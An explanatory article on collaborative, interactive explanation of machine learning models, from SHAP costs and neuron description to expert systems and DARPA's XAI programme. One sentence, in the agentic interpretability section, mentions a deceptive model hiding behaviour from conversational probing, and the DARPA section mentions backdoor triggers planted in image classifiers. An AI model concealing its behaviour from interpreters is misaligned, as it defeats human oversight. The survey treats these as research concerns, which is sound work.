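# Human-machine collaborative explanation of machine learning models

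## What is a collaborative explanation of a machine learning model?

A collaborative explanation of a machine learning model is an account of the model's behaviour that people and machines work out together over several steps. The idea comes from explainable AI (XAI), the research and methods that aim to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many XAI methods produce a static explanation, a chart or sentence that software computes once and the recipient cannot question, edit or extend. In a collaborative explanation, the recipient's questions, guesses and corrections help determine its content.

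### A model that predicts diabetes risk

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into a prediction. Developers choose the general form of the function, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until the predictions fit a set of known cases. One widely used set is the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, which holds the clinical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 and over, living in Arizona. Each record has eight measurements, which *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) lists as number of pregnancies, plasma glucose, diastolic blood pressure, triceps skinfold thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), a "pedigree function" that scores family history of diabetes, and age. Of the 768 women, 268 had diabetes, according to *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025).

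In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on these records. The network takes the eight measurements and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. It has two layers of 20 neurons each between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

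Anyone with the file can print every weight in such a network, but no single weight corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, because the effect of a high glucose reading depends on the other seven readings and on how 40 neurons combine them. Wachter and colleagues also built a similar network with only three inputs and 941 weights to predict law students' grades. They found even this network's internal state hard to convey, and the image-recognition networks they compare it with have more than ten million parameters.

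Some models are easier to read than others. A doctor can follow a short list of if-then rules from top to bottom, and people in medicine, finance and law have often preferred such models for that reason. But *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) points out that opaque models are often more flexible and more accurate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain a model after it has been trained.

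### Attributions, counterfactuals and circuits

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a woman a risk score of 0.80, and its average score over all records is 0.35. An attribution might divide the difference of 0.45 into +0.25 for glucose, +0.12 for BMI, +0.10 for age and −0.02 for everything else. Attributions are usually displayed as a bar chart.

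Two methods of computing the bars recur throughout the literature, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) breaks both into steps. LIME generates slightly altered copies of the woman's record, collects the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores; the weights become the bars. SHAP compares the model's output for many combinations of her features against a background set of other patients, and gives each feature its average contribution, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Both methods produce one number per feature, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) identifies two things that such a number doesn't show. A feature's effect may not be proportional to how much the feature changes, so ten extra points of glucose might barely move the score while forty move it a lot. A feature's influence may also depend on other features,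 so glucose might matter much more in a patient whose BMI is also high.

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the woman's actual record, f is the trained network and y′ is the score they ask for, in this case 0.5. The first term penalises missing that score. The second is a distance that penalises straying from the real record, and the search raises λ until the score comes close enough to the target. The distance adds up the changes in all eight measurements, each divided by how much that measurement typically varies among the women. Adding up changes in this way tends to leave most measurements untouched, which keeps the resulting sentence short. One woman would have scored 0.51 had her insulin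 level been 154.3. Another would have needed a glucose level of 158.3 together with an insulin level of 160.5.

Sentences like these describe what would change the model's output, but they are easy to mistake for medical advice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022), which applies a different kind of model to the same records, gives one patient a counterfactual with glucose down from 171 to 135 and BMI down from 33 to 25. The counterfactual doesn't show whether these changes would alter the patient's health, and Wachter and colleagues state that their method treats the measurements as if they were independent of one another.

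All of these examples are local explanations, because each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for instance by averaging attributions over all 768 women. An explanation can also cover a subgroup. Slack and colleagues report that among patients older than 30, BMI had an average importance rank of 2.86 out of eight features in a diabetes model. A local explanation can be accurate for one patient and a poor guide to the next. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales.

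Attributions and counterfactuals relate inputs to outputs but do not describe what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations in neural networks. A component is an identifiable part of a network, such as a single neuron, and a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular behaviour. In the diabetes network, one might suspect that five of the 40 neurons jointly raise the score when glucose is high and the patient is over 50. A researcher would test this by switching those five off and checking whether the score stops responding to that combination. The best-known circuits come from language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a circuit of attention heads (components that move information between words) that identifies the indirect object of a clause.

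Single neurons often make poor units of explanation. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Much current work therefore builds circuits from learned features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. A second model extracts these features from the model being explained. Even a circuit that passes its tests may be only one of several routes by which the network produces the behaviour.

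### Faithful, plausible, understood

A chart can look right and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. If the diabetes network relied on a quirk in the insulin column but the chart credited glucose, doctors would probably accept the chart because they expect to see glucose. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for high-stakes decisions, and they give the example of a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending.

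People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by inspecting it more closely, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve its users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

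Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model's behavior. A common one erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and results can differ between tasks and models, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

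Even a correct explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) uses statements about diabetes models that are true, false or impossible to decide from the explanation. In one example, a person's result would change from low risk to high if glucose rose to 135 and BMI to 36 together, but not if glucose alone rose. The explanation did not show whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven factors. People tended to read unstated information of this sort into explanations that they otherwise followed. Readers form a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works, which researchers have to measure separately, for example by asking people to predict the model's output on new patients.

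### Explanation as product and as process

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) distinguishes explanation as a product from two processes, one cognitive and one social. In the cognitive process, somebody works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social process, an explainer passes knowledge to an explainee, usually through interaction, until the explainee knows enough to understand the causes.

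The bar chart for the woman with a score of 0.80 is a product, and its designers had to guess what its reader would want to know. Miller's review suggests that they will often guess wrong because people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A doctor who wonders why this woman's score is high may mean "rather than low, as it was last year" or "rather than low, like her sister's", and the two questions call for different explanations. In a conversation, the doctor can say which one she means.

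*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes explaining as "co-adaptive", meaning that both parties adjust as they go. It contrasts this with an assumption in some early AI systems that only the human had to learn or change. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) compares the process to a student and a teacher working together to find the explanation the student needs. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats the outcome of such a dialogue as an artefact that people can store and reuse.

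### What makes an explanation collaborative

Whether an explanation is collaborative depends on who produces it, who uses it, and whether either side can change it. Software produces the static chart, the doctor uses it, and neither can change it afterwards. In a collaborative explanation, the person and the machine both contribute to the content, and each contribution can change what comes next. The user is often the person who helped produce the explanation, but a doctor might also work one out with a machine and then pass it on to a patient.

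An interactive interface does not by itself make an explanation collaborative. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) observes that many tools let people choose among plots or zoom in on them but keep the content of each explanation fixed, so "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". The paper reserves the term "truly interactive" for explanations whose content the user can adjust.

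*CERTIFAI* (2019), a method for generating counterfactuals, shows the effect of such an adjustment. For one person at high risk in the diabetes data, the unconstrained search returned a counterfactual with a BMI of 10.1, which no patient could reach. When the search was given a permitted range for each feature, it found instead that the person would not have been at risk if their glucose had been 34 lower. The model was the same in both runs. The explanation changed because a human supplied knowledge of which values are possible for a patient.

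A longer exchange can reveal much that a single chart of feature importance would leave out. TalkToModel, a system built by Slack and colleagues, takes questions in ordinary language and runs the matching computation on a model. In their sample conversation, a user asks about patients older than 30, and the system reports that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them. When the user asks what would happen if these patients' BMI rose by 10, the figure increases to 69.9%. BMI evidently matters, but the user then asks what matters more and learns that glucose and the pedigree function both rank higher. Finally, the user asks where the model goes wrong, and the system identifies a group of 53 patients, most with raised BMI but unremarkable glucose, on whom the model errs 62.3% of the time.

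TalkToModel does not change the model it explains. But suppose the doctor looks through the misclassified records and notices insulin readings of zero. In this database, a zero for insulin means that nobody recorded a value, and *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that 48.7% of insulin values are missing. A network trained on the raw file would treat these missing values as extremely low insulin. The doctor points this out, a developer marks the zeros as missing and retrains the network, and they request the explanation again. The person has now corrected the machine, and the new explanation describes a different model. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the same distinction between users who inspect explanations and users who correct them.

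The machine may adapt to the user too. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model should explain itself over many turns while keeping track of what its user knows and misunderstands. Because the user's replies are part of the method, two doctors who ask different questions will get different explanations of the same model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues concede the difficulty and suggest that the model write a summary at the end that people can check and share. They also accept that conversation may miss behaviour that a deceptive model has reason to hide.

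Collaborative explanation aims to understand the model itself, which is different from using AI advice to make decisions. A doctor who sees a risk score, weighs it against her own judgement and orders a blood test is working with the machine on the patient's case. She may do this well without learning anything about how the model behaves. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Its participants had to pick the most accurate of several neural networks, and the researchers studied whether conversation helped people understand and use the explanations. The two activities overlap in practice, since people often want to understand a model to know when to overrule it.

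Research on collaborative explanation has taken several forms. People question a model in conversation, or correct its explanations so that the model changes. Users of the same system explain it to one another. Some systems check what the person has understood and help the person see what the machine has learned from the exchange. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks now work with AI agents to find and test components and circuits.

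## Why are automatically generated explanations costly to build?

Software can compute a bar-chart explanation for one diabetes patient almost instantly because the network is tiny, with only eight inputs. Developers need more computing time, human-written examples and expert labour when a model has more features, when people want reasons in words, or when somebody has to describe the parts inside a large network. They still have to find out whether the resulting explanations are true.

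### The computing cost of Shapley values

SHAP takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are input features and the winnings are the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give feature i the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

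where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are available. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already present. The fraction is a weight, chosen so that the total equals feature i's average effect over every order in which the features could arrive.

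In an invented example, a model uses only glucose and BMI. Its expected score is 0.35 with neither reading, 0.55 with glucose alone, 0.40 with BMI alone and 0.80 with both. Glucose adds 0.20 if it is known first and 0.40 if BMI is known first, so its share is the average, 0.30. BMI adds 0.05 if it is known first and 0.25 if glucose is known first, so its share is 0.15. These shares, called Shapley values, add up to the whole rise from 0.35 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up feature effects, only Shapley values always account for the exact total, give a missing feature no share, and never lower a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

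The example needed four scores because two features form four subsets, counting the empty one. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so each added feature doubles the number of scores needed. The times below assume 0.001 seconds per subset, the fastest setting that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) simulate in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

| Features | Subsets | Time to explain one prediction |
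|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0.06 seconds |
| 8 | 256 | 0.26 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 features. Evaluating a single subset of features can also require many runs of the model, one for each background record that supplies values for the missing features. Fumagalli and colleagues use 50 such records in their tests on tabular data.

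A better algorithm is unlikely to make exact SHAP values practical to compute in general. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that several versions of SHAP are computationally intractable for a range of neural networks and for classifiers that combine many decision trees, so in practice people approximate the values.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. If the sample included every subset, the fit would return the exact Shapley values. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators that used 2,281 subsets, about one in every 470,000. Sampling random feature orders gave a mean squared error of 0.00011, while their own estimator, OddSHAP, gave 0.0000042. OddSHAP evaluates each subset together with its complement, the features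 left out, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs.

Approximation also introduces errors. Two samples of subsets can give the same patient slightly different charts, so users have to check that the estimate has stabilized. Many estimators also assume features are independent, so they may query the model about combinations of readings that no patient has. Another method in the same comparison assumes that interactions among five or more features have no effect. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on the cancer data, where the model was a set of decision trees, but its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's on a language model that classified film reviews. Users therefore need to know something about how the model behaves before they can choose a good estimator.

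Developers can avoid sampling error by using a model's structure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for sets of decision trees in a reasonable time. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, the researchers estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and over three years for attributions to pairs of features. Their result is compatible with the intractability proofs. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the separate Shapley values, so an algorithm can treat each tree separately as long as the model only adds up the trees' numerical outputs. This method does not work for a classifier that turns the total into a yes or no.

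Another option is to train a second network to produce the chart. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) did this for census, news and bankruptcy data. Its explainer needs one pass per prediction, whereas Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations of the model to reach the same accuracy. But training the explainer is worthwhile only when people want many explanations of the same model. If a doctor's correction leads a developer to retrain the diabetes network, the developer will have to retrain the explainer as well.

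### Explanations that people have to write first

SHAP can produce bar charts without examples of good ones, but written explanations are different because a network's weights do not determine which sentence a reader would accept as a reason. Developers have therefore paid people to write rationales (the reasons for an answer) or to label data with concepts that a model can use in its explanations.

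*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the largest collections of human-written explanations. It covers about 570,000 pairs of sentences in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For a pair describing an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed, a worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The explanations were written by 6,325 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They wrote an average of 86 explanations each, according to Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

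Much of the effort went into quality control. The web form rejected explanations that were too short or merely copied a sentence, and workers had to highlight the important words before they wrote anything. Even so, 11% of the explanations followed empty templates such as "just because X doesn't mean Y", and the researchers had to collect them again. In a sample of 1,000 that the researchers graded by hand, the error rate was 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs in which one sentence implied the other.

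This large investment produced modest results with the networks of 2018. A model that predicted the relation and then explained it gave a correct explanation for 34.68% of the cases it classified correctly. A redesigned model wrote the explanation first and derived its answer from that text. This raised that share to 64.27%, but accuracy on the task fell from 83.96% to 81.71%.

Language models can now write fluent explanations without a special dataset, which removes much of the work of writing them, but these explanations may not be faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training does not tie a model's stated reasoning to the computation that produced its answer.

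Researchers also buy human rationales to test systems against. For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built on such rationales, four medical professionals marked the evidence in 125 documents at an average of 31 minutes and $13 per document, or about $1,600 in total. For another part of the benchmark, general workers received $1.50 per document. The task took 21 minutes, far longer than the researchers had expected, so the workers earned little more than $4 an hour. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports payments of $2.00 per question for writing rationales and $0.30 for checking each one.

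Concept labels can take even longer to produce. A concept bottleneck model predicts human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and bases its answer on them. Users can read and correct these predictions, but someone has to label the concepts in the training data. The bird-identification task in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) has 112 concepts, so fully labelling one photograph takes 112 judgements. In biomedicine, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that a specialist spent nearly six months labelling concepts in 300 abstracts. A pipeline of language models then labelled more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150.

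Other projects reduce the human work without removing it. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts with 40 labelled samples, then requests human labels for the concepts a statistical model is least certain about. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its concepts from features inside an existing network, so people don't have to invent the list. For *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model generated the concepts, and the researchers then paid 477 people a total of $2,100 to assess them.

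### Describing a network from the inside

Experts do some of the work on the interface, such as writing the grammars for certain conversational systems by hand. Explaining the inside of a neural network takes far more expert time because the network has so many parts. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed this work at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with public weights.

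For each neuron, an expert read the passages of text that activated it most strongly, guessed what they had in common, and used a scoring program to test and revise the guess. The expert wrote about three drafts per neuron and took six hours to describe 100 neurons. The model has 458,752 neurons of this type. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, describing them all would take one person about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activity, and describing both would double the time.

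It is sometimes hard to see what a neuron's passages have in common. The passages for one neuron included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian message about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Descriptions that mentioned technical documents or reliability scored below 0.1, where 1 is perfect. The best description, at 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The neuron responded to spelling, which someone looking for a shared topic could easily miss.

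Language models now do much of this work. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Choi and colleagues made the process cheaper and more accurate. Their system collects the passages that activate a neuron most, and a language model writes 25 candidate descriptions. A second model, the simulator, reads each candidate and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word of new text. Each candidate's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

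The language model that wrote the descriptions cost $15,951 and the computing time for the simulator cost $5,174, for a total of about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, including both positive and negative activity. On the 100 neurons the expert described, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55.

Learned features can be cheaper to describe than neurons. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024 models), compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

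These estimates cover only the writing of descriptions. Researchers must first train a sparse autoencoder, the second model that extracts the features. Choi and colleagues count avoiding this computation as an advantage of describing neurons directly. Describing what each part responds to doesn't show how the parts produce an answer together, so explaining circuits takes further work, which researchers increasingly share with AI agents.

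### Checking what the machine wrote

About a quarter of Transluce's costs went to scoring, which measures only how well another model can predict a neuron's activity from its description. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions, and they warn that it may have learned to favor wording that people find harder to interpret. When they used a simulator without this training, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the absolute scores evidently depend on which simulator is used.

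An explanation's score also depends on the choice of test passages. Most of those in the Transluce study came from the top of each neuron's activity range, so a description can score well and still miss what the neuron does at lower levels. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. Explanation scores also fall sharply as the model under study grows, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page.

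Even accurate neuron descriptions are valuable only if they help people, and nobody can read all 458,752. Transluce therefore built an interface that groups the neurons relevant to a user's question. In pilot tests, the groups were sometimes uninformative, and the researchers suggest letting users guide the grouping.

Guide Labs, the company behind the report by Madsen and colleagues, provides a larger example of the gap between generating and checking. It wanted a library of concepts for labelling the text it trains language models on. An existing language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, and the language model named the remaining groups. The finished library, called Atlas, contains 33,732 concepts.

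A language model then judged 12.2 million pairings of a concept with a passage and rated 98% as at least minimally relevant. Nine people also tried to name 100 of the concepts, seeing only the words most strongly associated with each one. They rated 55% of the word lists as forming a recognisable concept, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent or noisy.

The human and machine figures are not directly comparable because the model checked whether a named concept fitted a passage, while people checked whether they could recognise an idea without its name. But the human test is stricter, and it covered 0.3% of the library. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names about as highly as names that other people had written.

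### Building the explanation into the model

Most of these costs arise because developers train an opaque model and try to explain it afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should instead use models that people can interpret directly. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the long Shapley sum shrinks to one multiplication per feature if the features are independent. If each point of glucose adds 0.004 to the risk score, a patient 40 points above average gets a glucose bar of +0.16.

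Madsen and colleagues add that explaining a model after training may fail however much work goes into it, because such methods look for meaningful parts that nothing in training encourages the model to form. The report cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. It also notes that two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input, so an explanation may depend on which model training happened to produce.

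The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, outperformed linear models on all three of their medical datasets. They also question whether simple models are always easier to learn from. In a simulation, they made an outcome depend only on age and BMI. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, so anyone who read its weights would have drawn false conclusions about the data.

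Rudin disputes that the trade-off is inevitable, especially for tables of data with meaningful columns. The evidence from Lundberg and colleagues counts against linear models, but it doesn't show that a short list of rules or one small tree would have done badly. For a problem with eight measurements, like the diabetes data, a developer can try the readable models before building an explanation for an opaque one.

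No short list of rules can write a paragraph of English, so language models were long the hardest case for Rudin's position. Guide Labs' answer is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before it produces each piece of text, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of contributions from the Atlas concepts, other concepts that it found during training, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is

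score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

Software can read every term directly from the computation, with no sampling and no second model. Measuring an input word's effect also takes little compute. Software replaces the word with a blank and records the change in score, which requires one extra run per word. Steerling-8B was trained on text with many words blanked out, so a blank is a normal input for it. The change in score is simpler than a Shapley value because it ignores what happens when several words are removed together.

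Madsen and colleagues tested how this design affects performance by training families of models with and without the concept component, over a thousandfold range of compute. The models with concepts predicted text slightly less well, but the gap did not widen as compute increased. With more compute, their concepts also became easier to tell apart and closer to their human labels. The component takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters.

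Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. In a benchmark table from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a web summary of the same work, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 over seven tests. Llama 2 7B scores 48.2 and LLaDA 8B scores 61.8, each with about twice as much training computation as Steerling-8B, while Llama 3 8B scores 60.0 with about 16 times as much. These models differ in training data and methods as well as interpretability, so the matched families are better evidence that interpretability reduces performance only slightly. All of the models are small by 2026 standards, so applying the finding to much larger ones is an extrapolation.

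The design also requires a lot of annotation. Before training Steerling-8B, Guide Labs had to build Atlas and apply it to a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its label would be incomplete even though its contribution was numerically exact.

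Access to a model's concepts may not be enough to fix its mistakes, either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary language model and concluded that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect.

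## Why did research turn from delivering explanations to interacting over them?

In the 1970s, builders of medical software misjudged which explanations their users wanted, and by the late 1980s some of them had concluded that explanation required dialogue. Interest faded along with the programs that had prompted it, then returned when researchers began trying to explain neural networks.

### Expert systems

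An expert system draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that its programmers have collected from specialists. MYCIN, a well-known example from the 1970s, helped doctors diagnose infections and choose antibiotics. Doctors could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or why it had not reached some other conclusion, and it answered by translating its rules into English. Under one rule, an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. MYCIN could display this rule but could not explain why the rule was right, because it had no information about how living there leads to infection.

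*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a similar exchange with XPLAIN, a program that advised on a heart drug. XPLAIN asked for a patient's calcium level, and the user could ask "Why?" The program replied that it was about to begin therapy, that it first had to check the patient's sensitivities, and that calcium could cause a sensitivity. A trainee could learn from this reply where the program was in its procedure, but not what calcium does to the patient.

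The computer scientists William Swartout and Johanna Moore used the phrase "recap as explanation myth" for the belief that a summary of a program's steps explains its conclusion. In 1988 they proposed that programs should interpret follow-up questions in light of the conversation so far and have several ways of answering, so that they could elaborate when a first answer failed. They noted that in a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic programs, explaining decisions to doctors came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th. Besides giving poor explanations, the diagnostic program MYCIN took 20 minutes per consultation, required staff to enter the data by hand, and needed computer terminals that the wards lacked.

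Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in such systems, Southwick wrote that an explanation's usefulness depends on what the user expects, and therefore on the user's background and the setting. In *Context needs in cooperative building of explanations* (1994), Brézillon argued that explanation "must be considered as a cooperative process by itself". To learn what that process involves, Karsenty and Brézillon studied dialogues between people working together (*Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, 1995). In *Joint Cognitive Systems, Cooperative Systems and Decision Support Systems*, Brézillon and Pomerol found that several families of decision software cooperated badly with their users, and recommended that such software behave more like an assistant than an expert.

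Teaching programs put some of these ideas into practice. GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to train medical students. It used the patient data a student requested and the diagnoses the student proposed to infer which rules the student was overlooking.

From the early 1990s to the early 2010s, few expert systems succeeded and research on explaining them dwindled, a period that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* calls the "explainability winter". When research revived in the mid-2010s, it began with the same goal of making a system's inner workings visible. This was now harder, because MYCIN's rules had begun as statements by human experts and could be turned back into English, whereas a neural network's weights do not come from such statements. The review predicted that the new systems would draw the old complaints about irrelevant detail and baffling language, and that their builders would have to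 relearn the lessons of the 1980s.

### Miller's account of everyday explanation

Miller gave the revival a theoretical basis. He thought that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He reviewed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

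Miller illustrates all three properties with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in photographs. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. The user then asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and it highlights them in the picture. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training examples. Finally, the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and learns that the program can only classify arthropods. Each question responds to the previous answer, so a designer could hardly have put all four answers into one chart.

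Experiments support the claim that people choose what to explain to suit their listener. In one study, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone during a school fight, and explained the assault to another person. They changed their explanation depending on whether that person already knew about George or about the fight, and tended to cite unusual facts they thought the listener didn't know.

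Extra information can also do harm. Other researchers asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also read irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had chosen the facts at random, which suggests that people normally assume whatever they are told is relevant. By the same reasoning, a bar chart that includes every feature may weaken the effect of the bars that matter.

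Miller calls explanation social because it follows the rules of conversation, such as being truthful, staying relevant, and giving no more detail than the listener needs. An explainer must also be ready to defend an answer. One study he reviews found that most statements in people's explanations back up a claim.

These findings strongly support fitting an explanation to its recipient, but they offer weaker support for dialogue. A system that already had an accurate model of a user's beliefs could, in principle, choose the right contrast and deliver it once. Dialogue is a way to find out what the user believes. The studies of George and David involved people reasoning about other people, so experiments with software are needed to test whether dialogue works better than a good guess.

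### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the largest early test of XAI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year programme that began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions.

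DARPA's evaluation plan compared people who received explanations with people who received partial explanations or none. It measured their satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The plan also listed "correctability", meaning finding and fixing a system's errors, but only as "extra credit". DARPA therefore designed its main tests around people receiving explanations, although several teams planned more interaction from the start. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas, for instance, wanted users to be able to correct the underlying model.

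By the end of the programme, the teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, the programme's manager, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

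Turek also reports two encouraging results from systems that people could act on. When users gave a self-driving system advice in the form of written rules, it became safer and their trust in it rose significantly more than with explanations alone. In another project, people used an interactive tool to check image classifiers for hidden triggers planted by an attacker, and did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. This shows the value of adding a person with a tool, but not that an interactive tool beats a static report.

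### How the EQUAS team changed its mind

One of the eleven teams described its change of direction in detail in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on EQUAS, the Explainable Question Answering System. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led the project with several universities. The team worked mainly on visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it, such as how many dogs are in the picture.

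The researchers first tried sentences, lists of features, and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. These helped people estimate how good the system was overall, but helped only slightly with predicting whether it would get a particular question right.

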